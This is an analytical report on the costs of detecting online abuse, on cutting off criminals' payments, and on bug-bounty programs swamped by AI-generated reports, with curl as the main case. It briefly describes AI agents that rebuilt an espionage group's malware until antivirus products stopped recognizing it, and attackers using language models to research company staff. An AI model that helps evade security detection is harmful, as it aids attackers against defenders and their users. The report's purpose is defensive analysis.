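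Both methods work best with people who cooperate. A newspaper has good reason to keep the record attached so that readers trust its photographs, but a scammer would want to remove it.

### What a check costs

AI has made text very cheap to produce, but checking it can be expensive. Zheng found that four Chinese detection services charged between $321 and $641 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), while generating the same amount of text with commercial language models cost between $0.10 and $25.

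At these prices, the most expensive service charges $12.50 to check a thesis of 30,000 Chinese characters. The most expensive model could write that many characters for about 49 cents, and the cheapest for 0.2 cents.

These are retail fees, and they probably reflect the market more than the technology. The company that charges the most reported a gross margin of almost 50% for its digital publishing arm in the first half of 2024. Some detection companies in China also sell rewriting services that lower the scores they report. The detectors in Zheng's experiment are small models that should cost much less to run than the large models that write most AI text.

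Cheaper detection would not remove the whole imbalance, though, because a platform has to check honest uploads too. Suppose each of the million uploads is 1,000 tokens long. Checking them all at $321 per million tokens would cost $321,000, or about $34 for each of the 9,500 abusive uploads caught. Even if the platform could run its own detector for a thousandth of that price, it would pay more than 3 cents per abusive upload caught, while an abuser would pay at most 2.5 cents to generate one.

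### Email filters, the best case

Email filtering is the strongest evidence that detection can work on a huge scale. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords) and malicious software, and stopped nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. In 2015 it said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. These are Google's own figures, and it published no test that outsiders could repeat, but they are plausible given how much less spam reaches inboxes now than in 2003.

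Blocking 99.9% of unwanted messages still lets through about 15 million a day. That is also only about the break-even rate for cheap spam sent from free accounts, so even excellent filtering may not make spamming unprofitable.

Email filters succeed partly because they use much more than the wording. They check whether a server has permission to send mail for the displayed address, how that sender has behaved before, where the links lead, and whether thousands of other people have just received a similar message. Users also constantly correct the filters by reporting spam or moving wanted messages out of the spam folder. An attacker who uses AI to word every message differently still can't give a new domain a history of ordinary correspondence.

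Spam filters have two other advantages. Spam makes up something like half of all email, so filters work in the top row of the table above, where even a 1% false-positive rate produces few wrong flags. A wrong flag also does less harm than falsely accusing a student of cheating, because the recipient can usually retrieve the message from a spam folder.

These advantages shrink when abusers are selective. A carefully researched email sent to a company's accountant from a colleague's hijacked account has a trusted sender and resembles nothing in anyone else's inbox. AI makes such research easier. Google's analysts have seen attackers ask language models for charts of who works in the finance and security departments of large companies. This information helps attackers write more convincing messages.

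Phone calls are harder to filter than email because the conversation doesn't exist until somebody answers. Before that, a phone company can check only the number, the pattern of calls from it, and whether the originating company vouches for the caller ID. It can block the call or display a warning. A signed caller ID shows that the number is genuine, but a scammer can call from a genuine number. Software could check for a cloned voice during the call, but it would have to work quickly on compressed audio, and the victim would already be talking to the scammer.

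Attackers can also use AI to evade security software on a recipient's computer. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products recognized the group's malicious programs. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program until the product no longer recognized it. In the past, a new detection rule forced attackers to spend time on new tools, but here the agents did that work. Anthropic concludes that AI is shifting the burden back onto defenders, although it qualifies its claim that attackers can outpace new detection rules with "at least in theory".

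The same case also shows the value of looking for misuse in several places. The group found a way around antivirus programs, but it used Claude to do so, and Anthropic could see that. Antivirus software examines files and an AI company examines requests, so a trick that works against one may not work against the other.

### What a match can reveal

The Russian group wanted military and diplomatic information, including drone designs, so there was no royalty or advertising payment to withhold. Detection works on spies and propagandists as well as on people who want money, provided they leave something to detect. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company banned two groups of accounts, probably from China, for political activity.

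Detection can also stop an attack before anyone gets hurt. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. The flaw let them skip the second step of a login if they already had the password. Google's analysts warned the maker and may have prevented the attack. They were confident that AI had helped write the attack code, partly because it contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. They didn't believe Google's own model, Gemini, was involved, so monitoring Gemini alone would not have uncovered the plan.

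A match often leads investigators to something larger. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts. The posts led to a supposed research institute in Israel, whose website was full of copied academic work and included an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people, so only blocking the posts would have achieved little. After OpenAI published the connection, journalists and other platforms could recognize the institute wherever its work appeared.

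In the Cambodian case, the accounts also contained records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular person, but the material suggested that some of the people sending the scam messages were themselves trafficking victims. An account fee or a daily cap might have made the scam less profitable, but it would not have given the authorities this information.

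## Did cutting off payments stop spam and online crime?

In the early 2010s, software makers, drug companies and payment firms tried to stop spammers and other online criminals by closing their payment accounts. Researchers followed several of these efforts closely, partly by posing as customers, so the evidence about what happened is unusually good.

### How little a spam email earned

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured spam sales by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of remotely controlled, infected computers). Storm's operators sent these computers the text and links for each batch of spam. The researchers intercepted some of these instructions and changed the links, so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy.

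Over 26 days, the computers sent nearly 350 million of the altered pharmacy emails, and 28 people tried to buy something, or about one per 12.5 million emails. Their orders came to $2,731.88, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. The copied site never asked for a card number, so some of the 28 might have backed out before paying.

The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet. If the rest did equally well, the pharmacy campaign took in about $9,500 a day while active, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. But spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails. At that price, sending 350 million emails would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times the value of the orders. The spammer's commission would probably have been only half the value of those orders.

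Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that the botnet's owners sent the pharmacy spam themselves. They suggest that new defenses might threaten the owners' profits, which may have been small. This is less obvious if, as they guess, the owners' main expense was the wages of two or three good programmers, because half of $3.5 million would have covered those easily. The researchers also warn against applying the results of one campaign to others.

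### From an email to a bank in Baku

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) follows one sale from start to finish. On October 27, 2010, a botnet called Grum sent an email with the subject line "VIAGRA Official Site" and a picture of pills and prices. The picture linked to a web address registered with a Russian company nine days earlier. A computer in China directed the customer's browser to a server in Brazil, which displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express. The checkout page came from a server in Turkey.

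A card payment goes through at least two banks. The shop passes the card number to its own bank, the acquiring bank, which sends a request through the Visa or Mastercard network to the customer's bank. If the customer's bank approves, it sets the money aside and usually transfers it to the acquiring bank within about a day. For this order, the acquiring bank was Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days after the order, the tablets arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

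The spammer only advertised the shop, which belonged to a business called an affiliate program. The program designed shops, arranged card payments and shipping, and paid spammers a commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale. One program could work with hundreds of spammers, all of whom relied on its bank.

To find out which banks mattered most, the researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. They sorted the advertised shops by affiliate program and placed more than 100 orders. Card records for 76 purchases led to just 13 banks, and three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

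That figure is partly an extrapolation. The researchers couldn't buy from every site, so they assumed that all of a program's sites used the same bank, and they found only two exceptions among their purchases. They also weighted the banks by spam volume, not sales. The study covered only drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Virus Bulletin cautioned in *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) that closing these banks would not end spam, because a significant share of it didn't directly sell anything.

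### Why a bank account is hard to replace

A spammer who lost a web address could get another almost immediately. Banking was different:

| What the seller loses | Price of a replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | Under $1 in bulk | Minutes |
| Infected computer that can relay a site | About half a cent to 20 cents | Available on demand |
| Account for taking card payments | Setup fees, plus any money the old bank keeps | Days or weeks |

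When a bank cuts off a merchant, the money the bank keeps can be the merchant's largest cost. Customers can dispute a card payment months later, and if the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund. Banks therefore charge risky merchants more, perhaps 10% of revenue, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary merchant. They also commonly hold back another 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days.

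Suppose a pharmacy takes $1 million a month by card and its bank holds back 10% for 180 days. At any time, the bank holds about $600,000 of the pharmacy's money. If the bank closes the account over illegal sales, the pharmacy may lose all of it. In the earlier formula, the account price rises from 50 cents to several hundred thousand dollars.

Few banks were willing to take such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study and found only one new bank. Three large pharmacy programs had moved to it from Azerigazbank, so the shortage of banks did not stop them from switching, but most other programs that switched chose a bank the researchers had already seen.

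The researchers proposed that American banks refuse certain card purchases from shops that used the listed banks. A single test purchase could reveal a spammer's new bank, probably faster than the spammer could find another. Visa instead classed online pharmacies as high-risk in June 2011 and increased the fines for banks that served illegal sellers. Brand owners began buying counterfeits of their own products and sending the evidence to the card networks, which identified the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the seller or face penalties.

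So this payment intervention began with detection, but the detection was very cheap. An investigator could find the account that served all of a program's spammers by spending a few tens of dollars at a shop, without examining millions of emails.

### What happened after the complaints

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested how well cutting off payments worked. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 affiliate programs, of which 25 sold drugs and 15 sold pirated software, and 429 of the orders went through. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints from brand owners. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

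They then checked what happened the next time they ordered from the same program, comparing 48 accounts that had drawn complaints with 185 that had not. All 233 had stopped taking payments. Accounts can close without a complaint, for example because of too many refunds.

| Next purchase from the program | After complaints (48 accounts) | Without complaints (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
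| Went through a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

Complaints clearly drove programs away from their banks, but it is much less clear whether they drove programs out of business. Ten of the 48 accounts had no successor, compared with about nine expected if the two groups had failed at the same rate.

The results differed between software and pharmacies, though. For software, six of the 16 accounts with complaints (38%) were followed by no further successful purchase, compared with eight of the 44 without (18%). For pharmacies, the figures were four of 32 (13%) and 26 of 141 (18%), so purchases stopped succeeding slightly less often after accounts with complaints.

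These numbers are too small to support much on their own. If two more of the six software accounts had been replaced, the failure rate would have dropped from 38% to 25%. Several accounts could also belong to one program, so a single closure might count more than once. And a refused order didn't always mean that a program had lost its bank, because some programs had learned to recognize the researchers and turn them away.

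The table counts a program that found a new bank as a survivor, but such a program could still lose a lot of money. It missed sales while it searched, and it probably forfeited the money its old bank was holding, which McCoy and colleagues put at more than $1 million in many cases.

### Why software sellers collapsed and pharmacies adapted

The best evidence that the software campaign worked comes from the sellers. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated software. A week later, another post there reported that all the programs selling software had closed.

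That was an exaggeration. Two programs kept their banks by removing the products of the complaining company, which Thomas and colleagues identify as Microsoft. Only a brand's owner could file a complaint about it, so the programs could go on selling other companies' software until those companies complained too. Another program processed its sales through a Spanish car rental agency's account. But most of the trade was in serious trouble within weeks.

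McCoy and colleagues attribute this to Microsoft's persistence in pursuing every software program and every new account those programs opened. A bank that accepted one of these programs could expect another complaint almost at once, so even banks that specialized in risky customers had little reason to accept them. Closing only half the accounts would have had a much weaker effect, because banks that had received no complaints could have taken on the rest.

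The pharmacies faced less complete pressure, had a larger and more profitable business, and found ways to adapt. Some replaced Viagra with generic sildenafil, hoping to avoid trademark complaints. Others disguised the type of shop. In 2010, nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code for drug sales. By the last two months of the study, about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. This was risky because a bank that discovered the false code could close the account without waiting for a complaint.

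Many pharmacies also tried to keep out undercover buyers. Fourteen programs telephoned new customers to check their orders. Others asked for a scan of a driver's license, and one asked for a prescription. The pharmacies now had their own detection problem, and their checks also blocked real customers. After one program began asking for photo identification, a spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Some programs stopped accepting new customers, although repeat orders might make up only 30% of sales.

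The complaints badly hurt people who sold pirated software and were expensive for online pharmacies, but nobody measured whether they reduced the amount of spam people received. A spammer whose affiliate program for pirated software closed could start advertising pills the next day, because affiliate programs were always looking for more advertisers.

### PayPal and the attack-for-hire services

Evidence about the amount of abuse comes from another trade, the sale of denial-of-service attacks. In such an attack, many computers send traffic to a website or a gamer's internet connection until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks by subscription, sometimes for only a few dollars a month, and in the mid-2010s most of their customers paid through PayPal.

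*Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes an effort by researchers and PayPal to stop booters. The researchers wrote software that visited 23 booters every day and recorded the PayPal account each was using, then reported the accounts to PayPal. PayPal investigated, froze the money in them and looked for other accounts linked to the same services.

PayPal accounts lasted about eight days on average before the reports began and about three days afterwards. The share of services that could take PayPal on a given day dropped from 70–80% to between 10% and 30%, and seven services closed. One booter went through 22 accounts, which lasted less than two days each on average. Most services that stayed open added Bitcoin or another way to pay, but many kept opening PayPal accounts that they expected to lose, which suggests that their customers preferred PayPal to Bitcoin.

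There was no comparison group, and some of the seven might have closed anyway, because booters come and go quickly. A leak from vDOS, one of the largest services, gave researchers a much closer look at what happened to its income. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) analyzed the service's payment and attack records, which covered two years, $597,000 in revenue and 915,000 attacks.

KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site, reported that vDOS's revenue peaked at more than $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted. In August 2015, PayPal payments were $12,458 (44%) below their average for the previous five months. Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360, which made up for about half of the loss. vDOS then tried other card processors, which brought in $18,167 in September. Most of them soon closed its accounts, and by June 2016 income from them had fallen to $1,700 a month. In the last full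 month on record, total revenue was just over $20,000.

The number of attacks also fell, from just under 100,000 a month at the recorded peak to just under 60,000. This is the best evidence in these studies that cutting off payments reduces abuse. But the attack records were incomplete, and other things may have changed over the same year.

vDOS's revenue fell by half, yet the service remained profitable. It had such low costs that nearly all of the remaining $20,000 a month was profit, and its alleged operators stopped only when police arrested them in September 2016. The attacks declined because customers left. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found that people who had paid through ordinary payment services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

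The earlier formula leaves out this effect because it assumes a single abuser who decides whether to continue. With a booter, the customers order the attacks, and a customer who wants to knock a rival out of a video game may not bother to learn how Bitcoin works. A payment intervention can therefore reduce abuse well before it ruins the business.

The revenue figures could also overstate the damage to the owners. PayPal could freeze a balance before they withdrew it, but nobody could freeze their Bitcoin that way, so the money they kept may have fallen by less than half.

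Customers also responded to a much cheaper measure. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) describes a UK advertising campaign, costing a few thousand pounds, that warned people searching for such attacks that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while those on other countries kept rising, but the apparent effect vanished soon after the ads ended.

### Shutting down servers and seizing web addresses

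Measures against the criminals' equipment could have larger immediate effects. In 2008, other networks disconnected McColo, a hosting company whose customers controlled some of the world's largest botnets. Spam fell by more than 35%, according to Thomas and colleagues, but over the next five months the spammers moved their control servers to other companies.

Takedowns of single botnets had mixed results. The Rustock takedown succeeded, but MegaD returned to its original level within a month, and the operators of Mariposa and Grum regained control of their botnets. Owners can often replace a botnet by paying other criminals to infect new computers, so a takedown may only add to their expenses.

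Luxury brands had even less success with seizing web addresses. Through the courts, they took tens of thousands of addresses from shops that sold imitations, but the shops' sales continued to flourish. A seizure typically took two months, and sellers kept spare addresses ready. In the Storm study, most people who clicked on the pharmacy emails did so within a day. The counterfeit shops mainly attracted customers through search engines, where a site can keep earning for longer, but two months still gave them plenty of time to sell.

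Police have had similar problems with booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examines an FBI-led operation that seized 15 booter web addresses in December 2018. The number of attacks recovered within a few weeks.

| Measure | Early effect | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting McColo | Spam fell by more than 35% | Spammers moved within five months |
| Taking down the MegaD botnet | Interrupted its operation | Back to normal within a month |
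| Seizing luxury counterfeiters' addresses | Removed tens of thousands of addresses | Sales continued |
| Complaints against software sellers | Most lost their usual banks | Many closed, while a few dropped the complaining brand |
| Closing vDOS's PayPal accounts | PayPal income fell by 44% in a month | Total revenue about half its peak a year later |

The comparison favors payment interventions, but it isn't entirely fair. The McColo figure covers all spam, including messages that sold nothing, while the payment studies mostly measured the finances of particular sellers. A payment intervention could hurt those sellers and still barely reduce total spam. In addition, the software campaign succeeded because Microsoft kept complaining, and a botnet takedown repeated every week might have done better too.

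Still, there is a good reason for the payment measures to last longer. Criminals could buy servers, infected computers and web addresses from one another, but they could not create a bank with access to the Visa network, and Visa had some power over every bank that had it.

### When criminals take cryptocurrency

Bitcoin removes that advantage because payments don't go through an acquiring bank that a card network can fine. Thomas and colleagues point out that authorities can act only against exchanges, the businesses that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An exchange can refuse a customer or freeze an account, but a criminal can hold the coins for months and then try a different exchange.

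For booters, the inconvenience of Bitcoin had much of the effect that a bank closure would have had. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that only 2% of people who signed up for a Bitcoin-only service became paying customers, compared with 15% and 23% at two services that took PayPal. The three services differed in other ways, so the gap can't all be due to the payment method, but it fits what happened at vDOS.

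That protection depends on customers who can easily walk away. Ransomware is software that locks an organization's files until it pays, usually in cryptocurrency. A hospital locked out of its patient records will not give up just because Bitcoin is confusing. It can hire someone to make the payment. A scammer who has spent months gaining a victim's trust can also guide the victim through opening an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, and a chatbot could now do this for thousands of victims at once.

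The most direct way to remove the payoff from ransomware is for victims to refuse to pay, which is easier if they have good backups. But the number of attacks can be a misleading measure of whether this works. Suppose gangs carry out 1,000 attacks a year, half of the victims pay, and the average payment is $100,000. The gangs collect $50 million. If better backups reduce the share who pay to a quarter, but cheaper tools let the gangs carry out 1,600 attacks, they collect $40 million. Their income has fallen by a fifth even though attacks have risen by 60%.

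This was a success measured by payments but a failure measured by attacks. Without the backups, the gangs would have earned $80 million from the same 1,600 attacks and perhaps attracted more competitors. But victims who refuse to pay still have to repair their systems, so total harm could rise even as the criminals' income falls.

Criminals also pay one another, and these payments are harder to cut off than those from ordinary consumers. A booter's teenage customer may give up when PayPal stops working, but a professional spammer who needs infected computers will learn to use whatever currency the seller accepts. Liberty Reserve, a digital currency company in Costa Rica, let people open accounts anonymously, and criminals allegedly laundered $6 billion through it. When the US government seized its assets, customers lost the money they still had there, but they could move to other digital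 currencies. By 2015, according to Thomas and colleagues, none of these had handled as much criminal money as Liberty Reserve.

Closing a marketplace can scatter its customers in the same way. Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, shut its main section for booters in October 2016 and banned their advertisements. According to *Assessing the Aftermath*, the services set up their own channels on the chat apps Discord and Telegram, and no central site replaced the forum. This probably made it harder for new customers to find and compare booters. Investigators also had to watch many small channels instead of one big forum.

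## What happened when platforms stopped paying for AI-generated work?

Closing a spammer's bank account took a complaint from a brand owner, pressure from Visa and a decision by a bank. A platform that pays people itself can stop paying without outside help. Several platforms have stopped or cut payments since AI made paid work easy to produce in bulk. One of the best-documented cases is a small software project.

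### A reward for finding flaws

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles all contain it, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at about thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026). A serious flaw in curl could affect almost everyone, so its developers put security reports ahead of other work.

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report security flaws privately. For many years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies support. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. *curl bug-bounty stats*, an earlier post on Stenberg's blog, counts 477 reports, of which the project confirmed 73 (15.4%), and $84,260 in rewards, or about $177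 per report submitted.

Bad reports were common from the start, but most took little time to dismiss. Language models made them look careful. On December 28, 2023, a user reported a buffer overflow, a common type of memory error, in proper English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding one. He asked the reporter where it was, got confused answers, and closed the report that afternoon. In May 2025 another user described an attack on curl's support for HTTP/3, a newer web protocol. The report included output from a fake debugging session and named a function that didn't exist.

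curl didn't pay for invented flaws, so these reports earned nothing. But the bounty worked like a lottery with very cheap tickets. Suppose an AI-written report costs five cents and a minor flaw pays $500. Sending reports is then profitable if one in 10,000 turns out to be right, and curl would have to reject 99.99% of them to make it a losing bet. Meanwhile, a person had to read every report.

In 2025 the share of reports that curl confirmed dropped from over 15% to under 5%. Stenberg mostly blames AI, including reports from people whom AI had misled but who didn't make that obvious. He also suggests that researchers may have found the easiest flaws in the first five years, which would have lowered the share even without junk reports.

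### Questions, bans and ridicule

curl tried to deter the junk before it gave up the bounty. In May 2025, in an announcement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg said that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI. Anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions to prove that they understood the problem. curl would also immediately ban anyone who sent AI junk.

Stenberg told an audience at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, that asking people whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work well because a banned user could open a new account the next day. He also ridiculed offenders publicly, which helped somewhat but didn't end the reports.

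The question failed because it only worked if abusers identified themselves, and answering honestly only brought them more work. The bans would have been more effective if new accounts had been expensive. Ridicule can hurt someone who wants a career in security, but probably not someone using an invented name.

### After the money stopped

curl ended its bounty on January 31, 2026. At the same time, it left HackerOne, the company whose website had handled its reports, and asked people to report flaws on GitHub, which hosts its code.

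The first results were unclear. On February 4, Stenberg said the early data suggested the change might not make much difference. In his weekly email of February 12, he wrote that reports had become less frequent, though some AI junk had already reached the new inbox. When he later announced that curl would return to HackerOne, he wrote that the flood had mostly stopped.

curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards, because GitHub's reporting system lacked features it needed, such as private comments for the security team. Reports then arrived faster than ever, but they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that junk was no longer a problem.

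| Period | Reward | Where people reported | Volume | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | About 6 a month | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fell | Too early to tell |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

The improvement lasted. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that junk reports had been practically gone since spring, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

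### Was it the money?

The new website may explain why curl received few reports in February, since regular HackerOne users might have needed time to find it. It doesn't explain why the junk reports didn't resume after curl returned to HackerOne.

Better AI is a more serious rival explanation. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), an article by HackerOne's vice president of operations, dates the start of the platform's AI-driven surge to February 2026, when more advanced models and tools came out. The security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, saw a similar change. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), said the team used to get two or three reports a week. Junk AI reports raised this to about ten a week. In 2026 the team was getting five to ten a day, but most were now correct. Developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg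 they had noticed the same trend. So curl's reports would probably have improved that spring even if it had kept paying.

But people who reported to paying programs had access to the same models, and many still sent junk. Submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or poor AI output, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports. Elastic, which makes search software, received more reports in the first half of 2026, but a smaller proportion were useful. If better models were enough to improve the reports curl received, they should have improved these too. This suggests that money attracts people who send whatever the AI gives them.

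Other evidence, however, shows that rewards don't always cause a flood of reports and that projects can get one without offering them. HackerOne compared the number of reports curl received in 2025 with the numbers for other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby, Node.js and Rails. Theirs stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. A developer at FOSDEM said that security reports to their project had increased by 600% even though it had never offered a bounty. Stenberg suspects that money was a big part of curl's problem but doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

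The programs may also define a bad report differently. In 2026 about 43% of the reports to curl described what its developers call "just a bug", a real mistake that doesn't endanger anyone (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). About 15% were confirmed vulnerabilities, so nearly 60% of the reports were about something real. A program that counted only vulnerabilities as valid would have called about 85% of the same reports invalid. This could explain some of the difference between curl and the paying programs.

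Ending the bounty probably drove away some people hoping for a lucky payment, but the better models arrived within weeks of the change, so we can't tell from curl's figures how many. Node.js could provide a cleaner test. It lost its rewards when the Internet Bug Bounty paused but kept taking reports through HackerOne, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. If its junk reports fell more than those of a similar project that still paid, neither a new reporting site nor better AI would easily explain the difference.

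### Good reports came anyway

Curl doesn't seem to have lost its good reporters when it ended its bug bounty, though that is a risk when a project stops paying. People reporting through the bounty found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in almost seven years. In 2026, without a bounty, curl was on course to publish 30 vulnerabilities before the middle of the year.

AI helps explain why people still reported flaws for free. A researcher who spends weeks finding a flaw may need $2,500 to make it worthwhile, but a smaller reward will do if it takes an afternoon and a few prompts. Researchers could also still earn recognition from curl, because a confirmed flaw gets a CVE number, an entry in a public catalog of vulnerabilities that they can show to employers and clients. Stenberg had written years earlier that finding a flaw in curl might be a "feather in the hat".

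Correct reports take longer to handle than obvious junk. By May the project was getting more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg, who typically works 50-hour weeks, was working more than ever, and his wife was worried about his hours. In July the developers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. They received only one, by private email, and Stenberg ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he says the break may have been the project's best decision in a long while, but he expected a queue of saved-up reports when it ended.

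By October, curl was getting about ten reports a day for several days in a row, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24. Two days later, the project began asking people to report minor and medium flaws in public so that more volunteers could help. Public reports give attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before it is fixed. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that risk because the flaws aren't terrible and the team could no longer keep up.

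curl has also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, reported 45 of them at once. The developers accepted five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Being stricter takes away some of the remaining reward, since an ordinary bug gets no CVE number. But curl can't refuse the numbers as freely as it refused the money. Reporters can appeal, and if the flaw is real, another organization will issue the number instead.

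By this point, most of the reporters were doing useful work rather than abusing anything, but they were doing it faster than a small team could check it. Removing the reward for junk could not solve that problem.

### Google closes one door

In 2022, Google launched a bounty for its own open-source software, including the programming language Go. In March 2026, it described a "massive surge" in AI-generated reports. Some contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw, while others described real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach. At first, Google cut payments only partly. It stopped paying for certain less important flaws and began requiring stronger proof for some reports, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

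That evidently wasn't enough, because from October 1 the program stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. Google said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that the "vast majority" were invalid. It promised an update in early 2027.

Google's pause went further than curl's decision in one way, because curl still accepted unpaid reports. But the pause was also narrower, since Google's program still takes reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems and outside components used to build the software. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that researchers with other findings can try Google's other bounties or a program that pays for security improvements.

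Paying for improvements has an advantage over paying for reports, because developers can run a proposed fix through automated tests before anyone reads it. Ordinary code changes to curl have to pass about 200 automated jobs, and at the start of 2026 Stenberg said such changes had caused much less trouble than security reports. Even so, by October people were sending so many AI-assisted changes that curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

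Google may also need outside reports less than it used to. One of its AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of one type in the company's web applications. If Google paid an outsider for running a similar model on public code, it would be paying for something it could do itself. A company in that position might reasonably cut its rewards even if every report were correct.

The Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions in spring 2026. It had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012, 80% for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. HackerOne, which runs the program, said that AI was speeding up discovery and that the balance between finding and fixing flaws had changed, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

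### GitHub pays strangers less

GitHub kept paying but changed whom it pays well. It first replaced cash with merchandise for reports that led to a fix but didn't show a significant security risk. Then, for reports made from July 27, 2026, it set up two price lists, which GitHub (2026) published:

| Severity of the flaw | Public program | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
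| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher can qualify for the higher rates with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. People without a good enough record on HackerOne can make up to four submissions while they build one.

The two changes reinforce each other. If 2% of someone's unchecked AI reports happen to describe a minor flaw, and each of those pays $250, then sending 1,000 reports would bring in about $5,000, but sending four would bring in $20 on average. A skilled newcomer who finds one critical flaw earns $10,000 and moves straight to the better rates.

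GitHub says it welcomes AI if the researcher has checked the result, and it doesn't have to decide whether AI wrote a report. People still have to review the reports to recognize good work. GitHub has not yet shown whether its queue got shorter.

### Using AI to sort the reports

HackerOne's own response relies mostly on detection. Its AI agents automatically close reports that are clearly spam, duplicates or outside a program's rules. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it.

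A cheap check like this could correct a serious imbalance between the cost of generating findings and the cost of reviewing them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg cites an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application produced 3,560 findings for $315, or about nine cents each. Reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about $36 each, if an engineer spent half an hour on each one.

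The agents now process close to half of all reports on HackerOne, and the company says they match or beat its human analysts on these simple decisions. But HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If the agents handle half of those, people have about 15% more reports to review than before, and the remaining reports are the harder ones. In October, HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within a day, but it also hired more staff and began requiring identity checks for paid programs, so its results don't show what the agents achieved alone.

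curl and HackerOne therefore dealt with the same flood in opposite ways. Dropping a bounty costs nothing and takes effect at once, which suits a project with few staff. HackerOne's business depends on bounties, so it has good reason to spend money on filtering instead.

### How a royalty pool pays for fake plays

In bug bounties, a person decides whether each report deserves money. Music streaming services automatically pay for billions of plays out of a shared pool, which is why Michael Smith's bots could earn so much.

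Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers. Each pays $10 a month, of which $7 goes into the pool, and each plays 1,000 songs. The pool is $7,000, so each play earns 0.7 cents. A fraudster then opens one more account and has a bot play his own songs about 19,000 times a month, roughly what each of Smith's accounts did. The pool grows by $7, but his songs collect about $131, about 13 times the $10 he paid for the subscription. Nearly $124 of the $131 would otherwise have gone to other musicians.

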